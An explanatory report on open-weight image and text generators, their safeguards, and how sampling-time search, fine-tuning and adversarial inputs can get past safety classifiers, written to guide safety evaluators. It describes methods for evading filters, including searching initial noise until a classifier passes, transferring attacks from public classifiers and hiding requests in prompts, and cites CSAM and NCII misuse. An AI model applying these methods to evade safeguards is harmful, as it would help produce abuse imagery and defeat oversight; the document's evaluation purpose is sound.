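# Open-weight generators and sampling-time optimization against safety classifiers

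## Open-weight generators, their safeguards and optimization during sampling

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training and determine what it computes from a given input. Many open-weight models are generators, which produce images (such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX) or text (such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's R1). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. It also notes that an open release cannot be reversed, whereas a developer can still open a closed model later, which matters for any decision to release.

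Developers add safeguards because image generators can produce images that the law or the developer's own policy prohibits, including non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor requests, block users and repair a safeguard that fails. When the weights are released, whoever runs the model controls the whole computation and can retrain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds that research on tamper resistance (how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model or its internal states) has mostly studied retraining. A lighter method changes the output without changing the weights. The user runs the model repeatedly, scores the results and adjusts the input until the score is good. Researchers routinely do this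 to get better images.

### How the generators work

Image generators are mostly diffusion models. A developer trains one by spoiling pictures: take an image from the training set, mix in random noise, and have the network estimate what noise went in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, write the spoiled image at stage *t* as

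*x*ₜ = *α*ₜ*x*₀ + *σ*ₜ*ε*

where *x*₀ is the clean image and *ε* the noise. At the start *α* is 1 and *σ* is 0, so the image is intact. By the last stage the two have swapped values and only noise remains.

Generation runs in reverse, starting from an array of random numbers, the initial noise, which the program passes to the network together with the prompt. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats, typically a few dozen times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, with structure and detail growing more coherent. Each noise estimate also implies an estimate of the finished picture, so software can inspect a rough preview long before the last step. Most of these models reduce computation by operating on a latent, a compressed internal representation of the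 image, which a decoder converts to pixels at the end.

Many samplers use no randomness after drawing the initial noise. For a given prompt, that noise therefore determines the picture.

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The program running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over a dozen candidates after "My favourite colour is". The user has no starting array to choose, but controls the prompt and how the program picks among the probabilities. The two techniques overlap somewhat, since the generators in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) build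 a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data, since a model has trouble drawing a kind of picture it was never trained on. Stable Diffusion's developers retrained version 2.1 on filtered data. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) lists the drawbacks: filtering and retraining are expensive, harmful content may survive the filter, and the model may perform worse. For general-purpose models, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

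A developer can also add a weight-level safeguard, which is a restriction trained or edited into the generator's parameters. Language models are trained in this way to refuse certain requests. A common method for image models is concept erasure, an edit meant to stop the model from producing a chosen concept, such as one artist's style. Developers need to test whether the concept stays erased. Such edits may also make ordinary images worse, according to *When Safety Collides* (2026).

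Other safeguards act during sampling. They leave the weights unchanged and use extra code to steer generation away from unwanted content, acting on either the latent or the encoded prompt. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained models to monitor the image as it forms and guide sampling toward a safe result, so optimization during sampling can also serve as a defense.

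Finally, a developer can supply a safety classifier, a model that scores a prompt or an output for prohibited content. A classifier that runs alongside the generator, separate from its weights, is an external filter. Stable Diffusion came with one that checks finished images. The equivalent for text is a guard model, which is usually a language model itself. Bengio and colleagues rate input and output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks.

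Filtering the training data and adding weight-level safeguards both affect the weights that users download. Safety filters and steering code are separate from the weights, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. They protect mainly when a website or app runs the model for its users.

### Gradients and white-box access

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 0.30, and brightening one pixel slightly raises the score to 0.31. The gradient lists how strongly, and in which direction, the score responds to a small change in each number in the input. Finding these responses by trial would take a separate run for each pixel. Standard software with access to the network's parameters computes them all in a single backward pass.

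White-box access means access to a model's parameters, and so to its gradients. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs, look at outputs and guess from repeated tries how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the inputs. An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access to the generator, and also to the classifier if the developer publishes the classifier's parameters. This is partly a benefit because, as Tse and colleagues point out, testers with open tools can imitate real attacks more faithfully than black-box probing allows.

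### Searching for a better picture

Sampling-time optimization means adjusting the noise, the latent or the prompt to improve a score while the weights stay fixed. It is usually used to improve image quality. Extra denoising steps improve a picture only up to a point, so Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, looked for a better use of computation. Building on earlier evidence that some initial noises lead to better pictures than others, they set up a search with a verifier and an algorithm that proposes noises to try. The verifier can be any model that takes a picture, with or without its prompt, and returns a number. The simplest algorithm draws many noises at random, generates a picture from each and keeps the one with the highest score. Others search near a single noise or branch partway through denoising.

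The main test used FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image generator, and DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. Without search, each picture took 30 runs of the network. The search had a budget of 2,880 runs per picture, 96 times as much, or enough to generate 96 candidates and keep one. The verifiers were:

- an aesthetic predictor, which learned from human ratings of visual quality;
- CLIPScore, which measures how well picture and prompt match;
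- ImageReward, which learned broader human preferences;
- a combination that averages a picture's rank on the other three.

A separate model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the chosen pictures from 0 to 100. With random search, Ma and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Verifier guiding the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Separate grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
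| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Combination | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Every search raised the separate grade, and the combination raised it most, but four points is a small gain for 96 times the computation. The grader was a model and presumably had its own biases. The gains were also uneven. In a run with 64 rounds of search, the score for accuracy to the prompt rose from 89.35 to 93.83 and the score for originality from 67.58 to 75.38, while visual quality hardly changed.

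Small models gained ground on large ones. PixArt-Σ has 0.6 billion parameters against 12 billion for FLUX, the sizes that *CachedSearch* (2026) gives in recounting the experiment. With search, and with about a tenth of the computation that FLUX needs for one ordinary picture, it drew level with FLUX on CLIPScore and ImageReward. (The grader had put PixArt-Σ slightly ahead before any search, so the grades are weaker evidence here.)

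The same table shows that a search guided by one score can make images worse in other ways. When the aesthetic predictor guided the search, the aesthetic score rose sharply but the images matched the prompt less well. When CLIPScore guided it, the match improved but the images became slightly less attractive. The aesthetic predictor tends to give high scores to highly stylized images even when they stray from the prompt, and CLIPScore favours a match at the expense of looks. A search that maximizes either score therefore also selects for the verifier's errors, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking.

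The effect was sharper in other tests. On a benchmark of prompts about colours, textures and positions, searching for beauty lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, whereas searching with ImageReward raised it to 0.74. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the team searched for pictures that an image classifier would assign to the right category with high confidence. With more searching, one standard quality measure kept improving, but the pictures grew less varied, and past a certain point the set as a whole resembled real photographs less.

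Picture quality suffered little. The loss on the neglected measure was around 2% on DrawBench, and the separate grader still rated the searched pictures higher. Ma and colleagues attribute the small loss to the fact that their search does not alter the model, so the selected pictures remain within what it had already learned to produce. Combining verifiers reduced the problem, as did the more local algorithms on ImageNet. The problem persists, however. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* calls verifier hacking a prevalent issue, and *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) warns of it in a quite different application.

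Ma and colleagues found that following a verifier's gradient back to the initial noise gave no significant advantage on ImageNet over search without gradients. It requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which they estimate roughly triples the computation per round. They think gradients could help with finer-grained goals, such as editing part of an image.

Search during sampling is getting faster. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) introduced a verifier that uses the generator's internal state instead of a finished picture, cutting the combined time for generating and scoring by 63.3%.

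### What the search can adjust

The searcher chooses the initial noise from which sampling starts. For the prompt "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere", some noise samples lead to images with the cube on the wrong side, so the searcher keeps one that produces the correct arrangement.

A searcher who optimizes the latent changes it between denoising steps, for instance by shifting a partly denoised landscape image toward warmer colours. Zhang and colleagues do this with a verifier's gradient in tasks that include planning routes through mazes. They caution that naive gradient updates can produce samples unlike anything in the training data, so they add some noise back and denoise again to keep the results plausible.

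The searcher can change the prompt's words or their numerical encoding, for example by changing "a dog" to "a brown dog running across a sunlit park". This can also improve safety. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a classifier to adjust prompts so that the images are safer. For a language model, the prompt is the main thing to adjust.

The goal of such steering fits in one line, again in the notation of Zhang and colleagues:

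*p̃*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*)^*λ*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the unaided model produces picture *x*, *f*(*x*) is the verifier's score, and *λ* sets how much the score counts. If *p*(*x*) is zero, the product is zero whatever the score, but if *p*(*x*) is only small, a high enough score can make the product large. Real samplers only approximate this formula, but it suggests why it matters so much whether a safeguard removes an output or just makes it rare.

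A safeguard that passes tests with ordinary prompts and random noise may still fail on inputs that somebody has searched for. Suppose that one random start in a thousand gets past a safeguard. A tester who generates 200 pictures has about an 82% chance of seeing no failure. Someone who draws 5,000 starts has a better than 99% chance of drawing at least one that gets through, and can use a scoring model to help find it. Before making the weights public, a developer needs to know whether a safeguard will fail under this kind of search.

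According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure covers AI safeguards broadly and does not measure how often they fail against searches over noise. Direct evidence is harder to find in developers' own documents. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering evaluations.

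## Deciding what the safeguards must withstand

Before testing a safeguard, an evaluator has to decide whom it should stop. A threat model records that decision by describing the misuser, their access, skill and computing budget, and the harm they could do. Without a threat model, passing a test means little, because almost any safeguard can stop someone who gives up after a few prompts.

### Writing a threat model

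*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes two threat models for open-weight language models. In one, a malicious actor who wants dangerous information downloads a model and removes its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. In the other, a developer fine-tunes the model for an ordinary job, accidentally weakens its safeguards, and then publishes it or offers it online, where a malicious user finds it. This accidental route belongs in a threat model because the malicious user needs no technical skill and doesn't have to modify the weights.

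Access determines much of what a misuser can try. Visitors to a website can type prompts and perhaps change a few settings, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights has white-box access and can also retrain the model.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated people. They also say that when a hosting site takes down a dangerous model, many casual misusers can no longer find it, but a determined one can still get a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

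For an image generator, a threat model might describe someone with a gaming computer and no training in machine learning who can follow published instructions but cannot write new software. This person will spend one weekend trying to make a realistic intimate picture of a colleague. The tester keeps the same skills, equipment and time limit, but replaces the intimate picture with a harmless concept that the developer has suppressed in the same way.

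The budget determines how rare a failure has to be. Suppose the computer makes a picture every five seconds, or 34,560 in 48 hours. For a 95% chance that none of them gets past the safeguard, the failure rate has to be below about one in 670,000. A tester generating pictures at random would need roughly two million without a failure to establish such a rate with 95% confidence. Searching for failures as the misuser would takes far less work, and the written budget sets how long the tester should keep searching.

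The kind of harm also affects what counts as a failure. A single intimate image can injure the person it depicts, so even rare failures matter. Dangerous instructions do harm only if they are correct. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimated a language model's danger by multiplying how often it complies with dangerous requests by how accurately it answers test questions on related subjects. They call the difference between a model's scores with and without safeguards the "safety gap". The gap widened with size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which range from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. A threat model written for a small model may therefore understate the harm of removing a large model's safeguards.

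OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) assumed a far more capable misuser. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the result with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level for biological risk.

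Such comparisons help estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If people already have an older generator that can draw the same prohibited thing, a failed safeguard in the new one adds risk only to the extent that the new one draws it better or more easily. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one over successive releases.

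### Where optimization matters

A misuser running a model on their own computer can leave out an external filter instead of evading it. Casper and colleagues call such filters "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model, so they exclude them from their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models. They still consider filters very valuable to release with a model, because businesses that build products on it can keep them running.

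A tester who optimizes the initial noise until a picture gets past the filter supplied with a generator learns something about the classifier. The tester learns almost nothing about the risk from people who run the generator at home, because they can switch the filter off.

A weight-level safeguard cannot simply be switched off, because the restriction is spread through the same parameters the model uses for useful work. Someone who wants to misuse the model has to change those parameters or find an input on which the restriction fails. Sampling-time optimization is a way to search for such an input.

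Optimization also matters when the output has to pass a classifier that someone else runs. A host that offers the generator as an online service keeps its filter on and can limit the number of attempts or close an account. Its users can typically adjust little besides the prompt. An upload platform, such as a social network, is in one respect in a weaker position because it receives only the finished file. The uploader may have made thousands of versions at home without anyone tracking the number of attempts.

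Some platforms check uploads by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. New rules from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The foundation is a British organisation that finds such imagery online and works to have it removed. Newly generated images are not on the list of known images, so a platform needs a classifier to recognise them automatically, and the person making them may try to optimize against it.

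The following table shows where an evaluator should test sampling-time optimization.

| Safeguard | Misuser runs the model locally | Someone else hosts the model | Misuser uploads the output to a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Relevant, because what the model learned is in the weights | Relevant for the inputs that the host lets users control | Not part of the platform's check |
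| Weight-level safeguard | Relevant, because the user cannot switch it off | Relevant for the inputs that the host lets users control | Not part of the platform's check |
| Steering code during sampling | Needless, because the user can leave it out | Relevant if the host keeps it running | Not part of the platform's check |
| External filter or guard model supplied with the generator | Needless, because the user can switch it off | Relevant if the host keeps it running | Relevant only if the platform uses it too |
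| Platform's own classifier | Absent | Absent | Relevant, because the user cannot switch it off |

A single release can end up in all of these settings. Bengio and colleagues note that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that its developer cannot make them install a fix. Malicious actors may also be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones. Those weaknesses are harder to find by using only the closed model, because its provider controls and monitors its use. A developer who expects other companies to host the model therefore has reason to test the filter and the weights together, even though home users can remove the filter.

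### What optimization adds to fine-tuning

Where the misuser has the weights, fine-tuning is the main alternative to optimization, and it works well. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* covers "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and keep it from coming back. Researchers have reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. This is another reason to write down a budget, because "tamper-resistant" has little meaning until the developer says how much effort the model should resist.

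*TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) directly compared fine-tuning with other kinds of tampering, including attacks on models' internal representations. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight language models, some with added defenses, and tried a range of settings for each pairing of model and method. A form of fine-tuning was typically the most severe threat, and the defenses that developers had added through safety training largely failed. The team could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 models, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). These were all text models, so the ranking may not carry over to image generators, where the searcher can also adjust the initial noise.

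Fine-tuning takes work at the beginning, but after that each output takes no more computation than usual, and one person can pass the modified model to thousands of others. A search has to start again for each new picture. When Ma and colleagues searched for better images, they used 96 times the computation of a single ordinary picture. Somebody who wants prohibited images in quantity would usually do better with a fine-tuned model.

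Optimization has some advantages over fine-tuning for a misuser, who doesn't need to collect training examples or know how to train a model. The misuser can also use it where they control the inputs but cannot change the weights, as on a hosted service. Fine-tuning a generator to produce prohibited pictures does not by itself get those pictures past an upload platform's classifier.

Optimization probably adds little risk to a downloadable model with a weight-level safeguard as long as fine-tuning remains easy. If developers find a way to make fine-tuning hard, misusers will have more reason to search for inputs on which the safeguard fails, and a safeguard tested only against fine-tuning might do badly.

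Searching for inputs that bring back a supposedly erased concept can also show, without any retraining, that the model can still draw it. Finding no such input is less informative, since the concept may return after a little fine-tuning. A developer with time for only one kind of tampering test should choose fine-tuning, but the two tests can find different faults, and a careful release would include both.

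### How people have misused open-weight models

The best evidence concerns CSAM. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, according to Casper and colleagues and the second key update. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for these offenders because the models run on the offender's own machine, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. IWF analysts have seen offenders advise one another against online services, for fear that a company would keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services.

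These offenders mostly choose setups with no external filter, so they have none to evade. They also fine-tune generators. The IWF describes a technique that has cut the skill, time and money needed to customise a generator, so that an ordinary home computer is enough. Its analysts counted 202 custom models on one dark web forum in December 2025.

An evaluator should not assume from this that every misuser is unskilled. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which covers 2025, describes some offenders using powerful hardware and complex workflows that take months to master. Offenders immediately adopted several open video models released that year. The IWF recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first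 half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

The counts are limited evidence about open-weight models because they include AI-generated material from any tool. They also depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The IWF thinks the true scale is larger, since much of the material stays on private devices or encrypted networks.

There is less evidence about the tools used for NCII. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Many systems have safeguards against this, but users sometimes get around them or find an alternative that has none. Bengio and colleagues also point out that most evidence about fake content comes from databases of reported incidents. Systematic data on how common such harms are remain limited, which may be partly because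 people are reluctant to report incidents.

People also remove safeguards from language models. In *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reported for Reuters in January 2026 that researchers had found thousands of servers running open language models outside the security controls of the large AI platforms. In hundreds of cases, someone had removed the model's guardrails. The researchers warned of spam, phishing and disinformation, though missing guardrails alone do not prove that anyone has used a model for a crime.

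None of these accounts of real misuse describes anyone using sampling-time optimization to get past a safeguard. The evidence that it can work comes from laboratories. Offenders may have had little reason to try it, given how easily they can remove a filter or fine-tune a model. It would also be hard to detect, because an image found by searching thousands of noise samples may look no different from one generated on the first attempt. Image files sometimes contain data about the model and software that made them, but the IWF notes that people can remove it entirely.

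## Why a classifier can be optimized against

Safety classifiers on hosting services and upload platforms can fail on pictures that someone has found by searching for ones that fool them. This weakness comes from how classifiers work, so classifiers used for harmless tasks have it too.

### A score in place of a judgement

A safety classifier gives a picture or text a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, it blocks a picture that scores 0.81 and passes one that scores 0.79. Lowering the threshold blocks more prohibited pictures, but also more harmless ones, such as beach photographs.

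The score approximates a human judgement that is itself hard to define. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wanted to study how to keep models from producing bad information, but had trouble with the word "bad". Human values "seem to be a moving target", she says in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). Developers collect examples, have people label them and train a network to reproduce the labels. The network learns whatever patterns separate the two classes, which may not be the patterns a person would identify. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) concludes that even classifiers with excellent test results do not learn the true concepts behind the labels. They work on naturally occurring data but fail on inputs that are very rare in such data.

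A search can find inputs that a classifier scores wrongly. The verifier hacking that Ma and colleagues observed is a mild case of this. With a safety classifier, the serious error is a low score for a clearly prohibited picture.

Researchers have mostly studied this weakness through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel them. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated them against linear spam filters in 2004 and against deep networks that classify images about a decade later.

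Most of this research limits how far the altered input may differ from the original. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain why no such limit is quite right. Stickers on a stop sign exceed any plausible limit, yet the sign still means "stop". With no limit, someone could repaint it as a yield sign, and then the classifier would be right to change its answer. The ideal rule would allow any change that preserves the meaning, but nobody has defined that formally. A search over a generator's initial noise has no original picture to stay close to, so a classifier that resists small alterations may still fail against it.

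### Ten thousand small changes

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one tells cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The features are the 10,000 brightness values, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the score is

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀

where *x* stands for a pixel's brightness and *w* for its weight. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog".

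A photograph of a cat scores 1.2. Each pixel is then shifted by 0.02, darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, too little to change the label alone. Together, the 10,000 shifts lower the score by 2, to −0.8, and the classifier labels the photograph "dog". A person still sees the same cat, because a change of one fiftieth of the brightness range is hard to notice.

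Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a combined effect of about 0.02, a hundredth as much. So someone who tested the classifier with random noise would think it very stable.

Shifting each input feature by *ε* can move a linear model's score by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that *ε* can stay tiny while *n* grows, so even a simple linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough features.

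The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the same fact geometrically. The distance from a picture to the classifier's boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1 here, so the cat is 1.2 from the boundary. Two unrelated photographs whose pixels typically differ by 0.3 would be about 30 apart. The textbook also shows that adversarial examples exist when a picture lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, because the score and the human judgement disagree between the two boundaries.

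Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on altered ones. The alterations were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Safety classifiers are usually deep networks, which are not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are still close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to work, because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. One deep network in their tests misclassified 89.4% of altered digits. Adding random noise to its training images left the rate between 86% and 91%. When they trained a larger version on altered digits with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training, the rate fell to 17.9%. That test used the same kind of alteration as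 the training, so it is weak evidence about other kinds.

Depth may even help, because a deep network, unlike a linear one, can in principle represent a function that resists small changes to its input. However, ordinary training does not optimize for this resistance.

The linear explanation is incomplete. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports some experimental support for it, but notes that not all linear classifiers have the problem and that the examples that fool deep networks should look different. Another explanation is that networks rely on patterns that help predict the category but people don't perceive.

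Some recent research traces the weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. A standard image classifier may have to distinguish 1,000 categories using only 512 numbers. The features then overlap, and each one leaks into the others. In the notation of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the network's reading of feature *j* is

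*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ)

where *a*ⱼ is the strength of the feature itself, and the sum, over all the other features *i*, is interference. Each product of two **v**s measures how much two features overlap. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the sum stays small. An altered picture can activate many at once, in combinations that natural pictures never produce, and the small leaks add up much as the pixels did for the cat.

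Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and they found signs that it does. Stevinson and colleagues consider superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question. Whatever the cause, NIST describes adversarial examples as widespread across model designs and applications.

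The cat example applies less directly to guard models, because a word can't be changed by 2%. A searcher has to replace whole words or characters while keeping the meaning. This makes the search harder, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of harm.

### What access reveals

A searcher who has the cat classifier's parameters can compute which way to shift each of the image's 10,000 pixels. If the searcher can see only the classifier's scores, they have to estimate those directions by testing changes to the image. If the classifier returns only "cat" or "dog", a change reveals nothing until the label flips, so the searcher has to find the boundary between the two labels by repeated testing.

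Researchers have made searches work at all three levels of access. NIST reports that recent methods without access to the parameters typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Running that many takes little time on a home computer, but on a hosted service it could mean hundreds of blocked requests from one account, which the host can notice. A host therefore gains some protection by returning only the decision, not the score, and by counting refusals.

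These measures are less effective if the searcher can practise on another classifier, because an input that fools one classifier often fools another, an effect known as transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues found that digits altered to fool an ordinary network produced an error rate of 19.6% in an adversarially trained one. Digits altered to fool the adversarially trained network produced an error rate of 40.9% in the ordinary one.

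Superposition may explain part of this too. Networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways, so they share weak spots. In artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues saw the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rise from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more similar. Real classifiers probably fall between those extremes. A platform that lightly adapts a public classifier probably gets less protection from keeping its version secret than one that trains its own on different data. If a platform uses the public classifier unchanged, anyone can test attacks on an exact copy.

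Some defenders have tried to make the gradient useless. If the cat classifier reported its score only to the nearest whole number, a tiny change to a pixel would almost never change the reported score, so the gradient would be zero nearly everywhere. But the altered cat image's score would still go from 1 to −1, because rounding does not move the boundary. The defense only makes the same weakness harder to find. NIST reports that researchers have since bypassed several defenses of this type, and describes a long history of defenses that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones. It therefore recommends adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows the defense and designs attacks against it. Adversarial training reduces the weakness itself, but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

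People who evade classifiers in practice may not use optimization. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They were made by simple means, such as cropping or blurring images, and showed no sign of optimization. However, the sample would not have included any page optimized well enough for the detector to pass it with confidence. Testers should still try ordinary edits before more elaborate methods.

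### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

A better classifier might seem to be the answer to all this. For language models, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that in some cases no sufficiently cheap filter can work, however well its developers train it. Their theorem on prompt filters rests on four main assumptions:

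- The filter uses far less computation than the model. Real guard models are often much smaller than the models they protect, because a large one would add cost and delay.
- The filter's developers can send prompts to the model and study the answers, but the filter has no access to the model's weights.
- Innocent prompts vary a great deal, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that somebody can make quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof.

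The best-known candidate requires squaring a number over and over, where each step depends on the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows a shortcut, but everyone else has to do all the steps.

Ball and colleagues' proof relies on the many arbitrary choices of wording that anyone makes when writing a prompt. Those choices can encode a puzzle that hides a harmful request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the choices from random ones, so it can block such prompts only by blocking innocent ones too. A model built for the purpose recovers the puzzle, solves it and answers the hidden request.

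Their theorem on output filters holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model, but it has little bearing on image filters. The theorem defines harm by a measure that represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the filter nor the model can consult that measure. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise in the output, and people can usually recognise a prohibited picture by looking at it.

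The theorem has limits, which Marinov and Fitzgerald set out in their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, who co-authored it. It shows that for any honest model, somebody could construct a malicious replacement that defeats the filter. It does not show that a model already in use has this weakness. The theorem describes a worst case and gives no estimate of how often a real filter fails. It also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although such a filter might have weaknesses of its own. Quanta Magazine therefore overstated the results when it reported that they should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

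Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argue that anyone who designs a filter without access to the model's internals needs the filter to work for every possible model. They add that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

Some practical evidence supports their concern. Quanta Magazine describes later work in which researchers got disguised requests past the filters of commercial chatbots, because the model could decode them and the filter could not. The revised paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds small tests in which many prompts got past two real guard models. But one of those guards, with 8 billion parameters, was larger than two of the three models it was paired with,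 so a lack of computing power does not obviously explain its failures.

The developer of an open-weight model can avoid two of the theorem's assumptions. Because it has the weights, it can build a filter that reads the model's internal state, and if the model is small, it may be able to run a filter of the same size. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a low-compute filter around a large model that nobody can inspect, but it doesn't justify leaving the filter out.

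### Filters that choose among several answers

A filter can also sample several answers from the model and return the one with the lowest risk score. Ma and colleagues used the same kind of search to generate better pictures, but here the risk score is the verifier. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) examines whether this search could reduce the rate of harmful answers to zero.

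They argue that a filter cannot stop every harmful answer if safety training makes such answers rarer but not impossible, and if the filter can query the model only a limited number of times. But under this argument, the rate of harmful answers that get through could still be negligible. If 42% of answers to every prompt were harmful, and each answer were independent of the others, the chance that 16 in a row were all harmful would be about one in a million. A filter that recognised harm perfectly would almost always have a safe answer to return.

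The measured rates were much higher. The simplest filter scored each answer by its keywords and returned the one with the lowest risk score. On prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, Dutt and colleagues recorded these shares of harmful output:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
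| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

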